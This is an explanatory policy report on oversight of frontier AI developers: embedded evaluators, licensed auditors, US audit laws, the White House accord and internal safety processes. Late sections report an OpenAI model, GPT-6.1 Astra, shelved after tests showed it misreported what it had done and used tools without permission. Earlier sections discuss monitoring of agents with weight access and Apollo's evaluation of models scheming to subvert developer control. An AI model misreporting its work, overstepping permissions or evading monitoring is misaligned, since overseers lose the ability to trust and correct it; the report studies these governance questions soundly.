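Suppose an embedded evaluator discovers that a company's monitoring misses some agents that can access the model's weights, the files needed to copy it. She thinks the company should stop using those agents until it fixes the monitoring, a pause that would delay research by a month.

Without an agreed procedure, she would tell the team that runs the monitoring and hope it acts. This seems to have been the arrangement at Anthropic in March. It worked for the flaw that staff fixed within a day, but Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public account describes no recourse for its evaluator if Anthropic had refused.

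Their first formal step is to take the finding to a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy. This person would have to review the finding and would answer for the company's response, which would take the decision away from the team whose work the evaluator had criticised. However, the officer would have to weigh a month's delay against a danger that has not yet caused harm, while colleagues and perhaps the chief executive pressed for the research to continue. Charnock and colleagues warn that such a person may have reasons to play down a finding, or may lack the authority to act on it.

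If the officer does too little, the concern would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This step creates accountability in Bovens's sense, with the oversight body as the forum. It works only if the body's members are independent of management and can force a change. It also requires a threshold for when a concern is serious enough to be escalated. The paper leaves that threshold open, and the evaluator and the officer are likely to disagree about it. Giving the evaluator the right to write to the board at any time would avoid that disagreement, but the board would receive some concerns that didn't need its attention.

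The length of the assessment also matters. An evaluator on a three-week visit may leave before it becomes clear that the company has done nothing, and might find out only on her next visit.

As a last step, if the officer and the board had both failed to deal with an especially serious danger, the evaluator would send a largely unredacted report to a government body. The agreement would specify in advance which body, what kinds of danger qualify, and what must stay secret. Charnock and colleagues suggest adding this step as embedded assessments mature. They reason that companies may refuse to host people who could report them to the authorities, and that nobody can require them to host evaluators while the practice is voluntary.

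That is realistic, but it means the formal route in the version they recommend for now ends with a body inside the company. If the board sided with management over the month's delay, the evaluator could describe the disagreement in her next public report, but the agents would keep working. Reporting to government would not necessarily change this, because only the EU's AI Office, among the public bodies that might receive her report, has powers to follow it up.

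Charnock and colleagues also want individual evaluators to keep any legal right to report serious dangers or wrongdoing to the authorities. Neither the AI company nor the evaluators' own employers should be able to punish them for it.

### Apollo's agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI announced its first agreements of this kind on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for several of them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, and may set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing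 OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.

Apollo's agreement is among the best documented. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organisation said that six of its people would work within OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is more than thirty times the effort of METR's first visit to Anthropic. They will assess four claims that, according to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

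1. Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' control.
2. Demanding tests give no sign that the model tends to do so.
3. The model never tried to do so while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about doing so, somebody would notice.

A single clear counterexample would refute the third claim, but no sample of records could fully establish it, because it covers everything the model has done inside the company. The evidence for it also depends on the fourth claim, since finding no recorded attempts means little if the monitoring could not have caught them.

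Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on the remaining three claims. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. For example, if Apollo found that one part of training had rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, OpenAI could ask it to remove the description of that training, which may well be a trade secret. Readers would see the conclusion and a note that the evidence had been removed, and would have to decide whether to trust Apollo.

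Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that her team had switched off a check to meet a deadline, Apollo would need either OpenAI's confirmation or evidence such as a log showing the change before publishing that. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

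There is a sensible reason for such a rule, because engineers can be wrong and visitors can misunderstand them. But it is most limiting for unwritten practices, which evaluators may only be able to learn about from staff. To ask for confirmation, Apollo would also have to tell OpenAI what it had heard, which could identify the source in a small team. Staff may already be cautious. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety and alignment staff, they wrote a letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In it, they write that former colleagues have become afraid to speak and to work in ways that used to be normal. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter gives one side of a dispute about the writers' own dismissal, but if they are right that staff are afraid to speak, evaluators will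 learn less from interviews, whatever the contract allows.

Apollo regards its right to explain its conditions and limits publicly as essential to the pilot. By contrast, the older OpenAI contracts excerpted in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required outside testers to get written approval before publishing anything, and classed the contract terms as confidential. Under those terms, a tester with too little access could have been unable to tell anyone.

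### How the terms compare with the promises

After the pledges and before the agreements, evaluators set out what they thought they needed in an open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter has more than 100 signatories and lists five conditions. The table compares the most specific of these, and the length of the evaluators' stay, with the pledges and with Apollo's agreement.

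| Clause | Evaluator Forum's minimum | September pledges | Apollo's agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The systems, data, tools and offices open to senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | Altman: "employee-like"; Amodei: comparable to internal risk assessors | Selected models, saved training versions, and relevant records and monitoring systems |
| Length | None specified | Amodei: ongoing | Four months |
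| Staff | Candid one-to-one conversations | Amodei: access to employees broadly similar to that of internal risk assessors | Conversations with researchers, but the attestation rule governs what Apollo may publish from them |
| Redaction | For a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety | Amodei: security, legal privilege, commercial secrets and third parties' secrets, but not unfavourable findings | Confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not unfavourable findings |

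On redaction, Apollo's terms come close to Amodei's pledge. They are furthest from the promises on access and length.

The Forum's other conditions are harder to check against a single contract. One is that a company should host several organisations with different expertise, and OpenAI has chosen four. Another is that evaluators should be independent, which the Forum takes to mean having no other significant business with the company. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

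The Forum also wants evaluators protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unwelcome finding. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, so OpenAI has no fee to withhold. But according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the two intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, and have not finalised the details, so OpenAI could still lose interest in it after a harsh report.

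Transluce's agreement with OpenAI lets its evaluators take concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive their complete, unredacted findings. However, the evaluators may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The risks of such models are the main argument for embedded assessments, and they are also the models that outsiders previously had the least chance to evaluate.

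Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity. Within two months, Transluce accepted terms that it openly describes as "not comparable" to employee-level access. This is understandable, since an evaluator that insisted on every minimum condition might have got no access at all, but it suggests that the companies have most of the bargaining power.

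### The argument over access

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but he says the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises AI companies made to President Trump in late September, and did not mention what Altman had said on 12 September. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a retreat from the stronger commitment, though he hopes the pilots will lead to it.

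Apollo itself complained less than three weeks after the announcement. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at the organisation Nightingale warned that with so little access, Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 5 December that OpenAI called Apollo's account a mischaracterisation.

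The public terms partly support Meinke. OpenAI had described a first stage covering several models, released and unreleased, and records of training and monitoring. If Apollo can now examine only part of one model's training, either OpenAI has narrowed the work or the two sides understood the agreement differently from the start. The right to explain limits has at least made the disagreement public while there is still time to settle it.

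OpenAI says access should depend on what each evaluation needs. It says this first phase concentrates on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, to complement its own safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. In 2025, it said it needed control over publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and that deeper access requires strict security.

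Matching access to need is reasonable in itself, and Charnock and colleagues also suggest limiting evaluators to the permissions of comparable staff. The two sides differ on who decides what an evaluation needs. GovAI's researchers would have the company grant requests unless it can give a specific reason to refuse. At OpenAI, Transluce can ask for more access and the company decides. Transluce will publish what it requested and which requests OpenAI declined, so its report should show whether the principle of matching access to need has been used to justify giving access or withholding it.

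Anthropic's pledge was the more detailed of the two, so it will be easier to hold the company to it. METR has since published a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, and it saw examples withheld from the public version. Anthropic has also acted on the wider aim of slowing down. EconoTimes reported in December that the company had postponed its next major training run until at least January 2027 and would wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research.

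Anthropic chose those measures itself, and OpenAI will be equally free to decide how to respond when Apollo finishes. If Apollo concludes that nobody would notice a model reasoning about how to escape its developers' control, it can publish that conclusion and say which evidence OpenAI made it remove, but OpenAI's executives and board will decide whether to keep training the model.

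## Licensed auditors check the company's claims

METR, Apollo and the other embedded evaluators worked by invitation, on terms the companies largely set. Supporters of licensed auditing want outside checks to be routine. The specialists would stay in private firms, and a public body would license the firms it judged competent and independent enough, much as governments do with the accountants who check large companies' books. The body could withdraw the licence of a firm that did the work badly.

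Private firms can pay specialists more than a government can, which helps them compete with AI companies for the same people. Governments would also save money if AI companies paid for the audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a months-long audit of one leading company would cost $1 million or more. Six such audits would use over half of the $10 million that CAISI receives each year.

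Licensing would also make the specialists more accountable. The hypothetical virologist answered mainly to her own profession, but a licensed auditor would answer to a body that could put her firm out of business. That body would need to be able to recognise a bad test, though it would not have to repeat every test.

### What an audit could establish

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that outside specialists use confidential information to verify leading AI companies' claims about safety and security. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce and the product-testing firm UL Solutions, all of which could gain business if audits became standard.

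Auditors would examine the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. A company might control its public chatbot well while its staff use an unreleased version with fewer restrictions. It might protect the chatbot from hackers but leave the computers that store its models exposed. Findings can also go out of date within days.

Because few audits could check all of this, Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance so that readers know how far to trust a conclusion.

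| Level | What auditors can see | What they might conclude | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Several versions of one system through an API, and some internal documents, usually for a few weeks | Three weeks of testing gave no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
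| 2. Moderate | Sample logs, decision records, safety documents and staff in several departments, for months | The company's own tests gave the same results when auditors repeated them, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | All models, systems and decisions, for several years | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring itself |
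| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections, continuously | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The largest step is from level 2 to level 3. At the lower levels, auditors can catch mistakes and carelessness, but they assume the company is not actively deceiving them. In the hypothetical company, a level 1 auditor would ask the model her own questions about viruses and read the company's account of its testing. A level 2 auditor would repeat some of the tests and check whether the head of releases had followed the company's own rules. Neither would likely find a second, more capable model that managers had decided not to mention.

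Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible with existing technology. The audits that companies can buy in the near future should therefore reassure someone who thinks an AI company is honest but may be careless, though they offer much less to someone who suspects it of hiding things.

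Customers, insurers, investors and officials are meant to rely on the auditor's opinion without seeing the company's secrets. The board, senior executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report. The company could publish a summary stating the audit's scope, level and conclusions, and the auditor would confirm that the summary was fair. An insurer who saw "level 1" would know that the auditor had not looked for fraud.

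### From licence to loss of licence

American legislators usually call a licensed auditor an independent verification organisation (IVO). Kalkar and colleagues, who themselves work for bodies that evaluate AI, set out in November 2026 how a full IVO regime might operate. One of their examples is an AI tutor that an education company has built on another company's model. Its audit would go roughly as follows:

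1. **Designation.** A licensing body checks an IVO's expertise, its quality controls and its conflicts of interest. The licence covers only defined kinds of work, so an IVO that may audit classroom tutors may not audit tools for cyberattacks.
2. **Engagement.** The tutor meets the criteria that lawmakers have set for an independent audit. Qualified IVOs bid by submitting a plan that names the question, the version of the tutor, the methods and the evidence they need. A separate administrator, which also collects the companies' fees, picks the winner. The education company can object that an IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks a skill, but it cannot choose its own auditor.
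3. **Access.** The IVO requests information from both the education company and the developer of the underlying model. If either company objects, it proposes an alternative, and an arbitration authority makes a binding decision.
4. **Testing.** The IVO follows its plan and records any changes. It reports planned tests separately from anything it discovered while exploring.
5. **Findings.** The IVO links each conclusion to its evidence and states what it could not test. The company can correct a problem, after which the IVO tests again, or dispute the finding before a panel of other IVOs. Unresolved disagreements stay in the record.
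6. **Use.** Schools, insurers, regulators and courts decide what to do about the findings, and the public receives a statement of the result and its limits.
7. **Review.** The licensing body inspects some audits at random, along with high-stakes ones and any that attract credible complaints. An IVO that drew unsupported conclusions has to do the work again at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures stop it from taking new work and can cost it the licence.

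An IVO that could not get the evidence it needed would report "insufficient evidence". Kalkar and colleagues want this to be a valid result so that a company cannot pass by withholding documents. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do, when a company withholds evidence without justification.

The two proposals conflict over what a finding should cover. Kalkar and colleagues would apply it only to one version of a system in one use, never to the developer in general, whereas Brundage and colleagues think it is most important to assess the company as a whole. The better scope probably depends on the danger. A school needs to know how the tutor behaves with children, and an audit of the model's developer would reveal little about that. But the risk that a model is stolen, or that an unreleased one misbehaves, depends on how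 the developer runs its business, which an audit of a tutor would not examine.

Most of the institutions in this scheme do not exist, including the fee administrator and the bodies that would certify individual evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues would first license IVOs on what the licensing body can already check, such as expertise and written procedures, then add requirements as researchers establish which methods work. They also suggest borrowing forensic laboratories' practice of giving examiners test cases disguised as ordinary work.

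### What auditors should not decide

Above all, Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers, rather than IVOs, to decide which risks warrant government intervention. Lawmakers would set the criteria, such as how severe and reversible the harm could be, how much the system does on its own and how vulnerable the affected people are. The IVO would only apply them. Kalkar and colleagues worry that the outlook evaluators share with AI company staff could otherwise become public policy without anyone voting for it. An auditor who could declare that a risk needed auditing would also be creating demand for her own services.

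Jasanoff's objection to separating science from policy applies here too, because an IVO that drafts the plan for the tutor's audit chooses which pupils and subjects to include. Kalkar and colleagues partly answer this objection by proposing that a standards body set minimum requirements for every audit and that the IVO be required to record its plan before testing begins, so others could at least see and challenge its choices.

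According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has offered Congress a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to come from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model, and be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues object that such thresholds put developers' concerns ahead of more common harms. For example, an auditor's finding that an AI tutor was failing thousands of pupils would not meet the thresholds.

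The IVO would not write the standards it audits against, certify its own evaluators, settle disputes about its own findings or sell advice on fixing the problems it finds. The licensing body would not carry out evaluations, because it would then be competing with the firms it supervises and might have to judge its own methods.

### Laws and bills in the United States

California has created licences for auditors but does not require any audits, unlike Illinois, which requires them but does not license the auditors. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that it sets out how IVOs can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. SB 813 does not require AI companies to hire an IVO. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB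 813* (2026) names Fathom, which promotes IVOs, as the bill's source. Fathom also published the survey in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs.

Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, will require developers to have an outside audit every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with the laws of California and New York, which generally leave developers to assess and describe their own risk management. The table compares these laws with Connecticut's pilot and the two main federal proposals. The Connecticut and federal entries are based on Kalkar and colleagues.

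| Law or bill | Who must have an audit | Who audits | From when | Consequences and other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law, September 2026) | Nobody | IVOs designated by the Government Operations Agency | IVOs to obtain designation by 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues | No penalty for going without an audit |
| Illinois SB 315 (law, July 2026) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | A competent, financially independent third party hired by the developer | 1 January 2028, then annually | Civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
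| Connecticut HB 5222 (law, May 2026) | Nobody; companies can volunteer their systems | Up to five IVOs approved by the Department of Consumer Protection | Pilot programme created in May 2026 | A verified company can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (federal discussion draft, June 2026) | Developers of frontier models | IVOs licensed by CAISI | Not law; would require audits twice a year | IVOs immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct; some state AI laws overridden |
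| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill, July 2026) | Very large frontier developers | IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce | Not law; would require audits twice a year | CAISI to develop evaluation standards |

Illinois has the only audit duty in the table that is already law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the duty covers, and about the same as the estimated cost of a level 2 audit. A company that expected to be caught only once would have little financial reason to comply, although a lawsuit by the attorney general would also be embarrassing. The bill's summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) includes rules on auditors' access and on publishing audit results, so outsiders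 should learn more than whether an audit took place.

CAISI already tests models, and the federal draft would also have it license the private firms that do similar work. Kalkar and colleagues want to keep these two roles apart. The draft would also give auditors immunity for everything short of wilful misconduct, which would protect careless auditors. Brundage and colleagues favour some legal protection, since a small firm might otherwise refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit. But they would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and they warn against leaving nobody liable when an audited system causes harm.

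Other states have gone less far. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence and let each IVO choose which risks to assess, an approach close to what Kalkar and colleagues oppose.

### The White House accord

Congress has passed neither proposal. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the White House accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump opposes. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with Trump on 29 September. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of protection:

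1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the other three layers and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also have until 31 January to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place. An auditor hired on time could start work a month before it has any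 agreed minimum standards to audit against.

The auditor's task has also become less clear. In September it was to assess whether a company's controls worked. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". The wording may just be loose, but monitoring models is the first layer's job, and an auditor who did it would be poorly placed to judge whether the monitoring worked.

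The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms, but her description of the gap is fair. OpenAI counts its embedded assessments toward the accord, and Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture on an evaluation practice. Either company could say it had hired its auditor, although an accountant, a consultant and an interpretability laboratory would examine very different things.

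The external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. The commitments announced so far do not include sending those reports to a regulator or publishing them. Duball notes that nobody announced any means of enforcement, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that missed the deadline would face bad publicity and perhaps the president's displeasure, but no fine. Unlike a licensing regime, the accord provides for auditors but no licence, and the board is the only body with a formal role in questioning the company about the auditors' findings.

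### Weak points and the proposers' replies

Auditors who compete for clients have a reason to please them. Kalkar and colleagues cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that failed to get a top rating for its mortgage-backed securities from one agency could try another, and the agencies knew it. The American government had officially recognized those agencies, but that did not prevent the problem. The same problem could arise in AI as soon as several firms offered to audit the same developer.

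Kalkar and colleagues propose taking the choice of auditor away from the company. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, so that a company could not look for the auditor that asked for the least access. They also propose a public overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The overseer could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access and check whether the conclusions matched. Removing the company's choice seems the stronger remedy, because an overseer would catch a lenient auditor only after the audit, if at all. But it would require a law, and both Illinois and the accord let companies hire their own auditors.

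The lack of standards is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors have no accepted, detailed criteria for frontier AI, and that existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy but specify little about its contents. Illinois requires each large developer to write its own safety framework. An auditor who checked only whether a company had followed its framework could give a favourable opinion to one that had promised very little. But if official criteria were detailed, companies might work toward meeting them even as the technology made them outdated. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading laboratory's model releases at about two months, while standards bodies usually take years to produce a standard.

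The proposers would fix the goals of an audit and let the methods change. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors judge a company against good industry practice as well as its own promises, and would publish figures on how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would require an IVO to admit when no reliable method exists for a question. These rules are sensible for honest auditors, but two honest auditors with different ideas of good practice could still disagree about the same company. Until somebody settles on criteria, an overseer would struggle to tell a lenient judgement from a reasonable one.

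People may also treat a licence as a guarantee of safety. The licence shows that the auditor is qualified, but a customer who reads that a licensed auditor has examined a model may think the model itself has official approval. Desai gives the example of customers mistaking a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement. The company would benefit from this mistake without having to make a false statement.

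Under both proposals, every public statement about an audit would give its scope and exclusions. Brundage and colleagues would also have a certificate lapse or drop to a lower level when the system changed significantly. They also oppose giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for a shallow audit. These disclosures may work for insurers and large buyers, who employ people to read them, but they are less likely to help a parent choosing an AI tutor.

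Courts will face the same difficulty in Connecticut, where a company can use a favourable audit in its defence. If its product had changed since the audit, the judge would have to decide whether the finding still applied to the version that caused the harm.

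## Company safety staff advise a named executive

In the fourth arrangement, a company's own safety staff advise a senior executive, who decides what to do. Auditors and embedded evaluators mostly check work that these staff have already done. The leading developers already work roughly like this, and the White House accord commits its signatories to having internal safety teams. The main dispute is whether the specialists should only advise or should also have some veto power.

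### The developers' case

Developers argue that their own staff know the system best. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its researchers tried to retrain it to be dangerous in biology or hacking, to see whether a malicious user could do the same. OpenAI later explained that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and skill for such experiments, so it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. Insiders were probably the only people who could have run this test, but the assessors' comments led OpenAI to change the final version of the experiment and improved it.

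Staff can also act during training. If an engineer notices halfway through that a model's reports have started to include checks it skipped, she can ask her colleagues to change what the training rewards that afternoon. An auditor who arrives just before release can only report the problem in the finished model. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was keeping its most advanced training paused while it worked out alignment benchmarks. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

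The third argument is that a company whose model causes harm faces lawsuits, lost customers and angry regulators, while an outside tester who misses the problem loses much less. The argument holds for ordinary harms but not for the worst ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, covers risks of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A large AI company could survive a $1 billion bill, but an epidemic could cost far more than the company is worth, and the victims and taxpayers would bear the rest. The company would bear much of the cost of a delay, though, so it has more reason to avoid delays than epidemics.

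### How a finding travels at OpenAI

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* describes how safety staff's advice reaches the executive in more detail than rival companies' documents do. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

1. **Safety staff advise.** They run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model looks dangerous, a second report describes the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain.
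2. **The Safety Advisory Group advises.** This internal group decides whether the model has reached a danger threshold, and can ask for deeper testing. It then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
3. **The chief executive approves or stops.** The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.
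4. **The board can overrule.** Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

The advisory group cannot hold up a release by withholding its advice, because the framework gives it no ability to "filibuster" and lets executives decide without that advice. Executives also appoint the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. A member who repeatedly advised against releases would depend on those same executives for reappointment. However, the company must document its reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendations.

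The strongest check is therefore the board's committee. In an update for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved. The committee's position became firmer later that year, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained. It ranks as most important the requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. Delaware's attorney general also stated that the committee could halt a release even if it was permissible under the company's own risk thresholds. The committee now belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated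 Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

This path may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing overhead. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff at the start of this path, in July, but OpenAI denies this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

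### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has given one safety official more than an advisory role. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, safety staff sent their report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decided whether the model had reached a danger threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. The officer's duties included approving training and release decisions so, on a plain reading, the officer could have held up a release by refusing to approve it.

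If the two decided to go ahead, they first had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy did not require either body to approve the release. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Its main power is to elect a majority of the directors, who can replace the chief executive. This power is strong, but it is slow to use when a release is only days away.

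In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around regular public risk reports and dropped its earlier promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. This leaves more to the judgement of its executives, so it matters more who they are. In 2024 the company made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Those roles give him the knowledge and standing to stop a project, but also a stake in the research he might have to stop.

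Google DeepMind relies on committees to review safety. Its Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case for any model that reaches a "critical capability level", and the February 2025 version allowed general release only after an appropriate company body had judged that case adequate. It listed three bodies that might review the company's plans for such a model, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A council whose approval is required has more power than OpenAI's group, which only advises. But the February version did not name an individual accountable for the approval or describe a way for the councils to take a matter to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

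The table compares the powers in the versions described above. For Anthropic, that means the policy of May 2025.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Advise | Advise | Advise |
| Internal group or officer | Safety Advisory Group advises | Responsible Scaling Officer approves or stops, jointly with the chief executive | Company councils approve or reject the safety case |
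| Chief executive | Approves or stops, or designates someone who does | Approves or stops, jointly with the officer | No separate step |
| Board, committee or trust | Committee can stop a release; board can overrule | Board and trust learn of a decision before release; trust elects most directors | No step set out |

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It was meant for ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it had cancelled the release. Zeff reported that the launch had been days or weeks away (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, The Wall Street Journal, 2026).

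The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But internal tests showed that it was less honest with users than its immediate predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

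This case is good evidence that internal testing can hold back a nearly finished product. The objection came from researchers inside the company, as supporters of this arrangement would predict. The case is weaker evidence that the formal process worked. Jain explained the decision publicly, but the framework assigned it to the chief executive or a designated person. To judge the process, an outsider would need to know what the Safety Advisory Group recommended and whether anyone senior had argued for release.

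OpenAI was also under less pressure to release GPT-6.1 Astra than it might have been. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, so customers already had something new. They would probably have disliked GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, too, since an assistant that misreports its work and uses tools without permission is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI also had reasons to look careful that month, because Altman supported slowing down and the White House accord was signed the day after the announcement.

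A harder test would be a model that customers love but that endangers other people, ready for release just after a rival has taken the lead. The chief executive would then have much more reason to accept the remaining risk. Under the framework, if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and it stays more protective than the competitor. These are real limits, but the executive judges whether the company has met the first.

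GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor, came closer to that test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the framework. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards. That may well have been the right decision, but it means the company's highest danger rating did not by itself keep a model off the market.

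### A stop that someone has used

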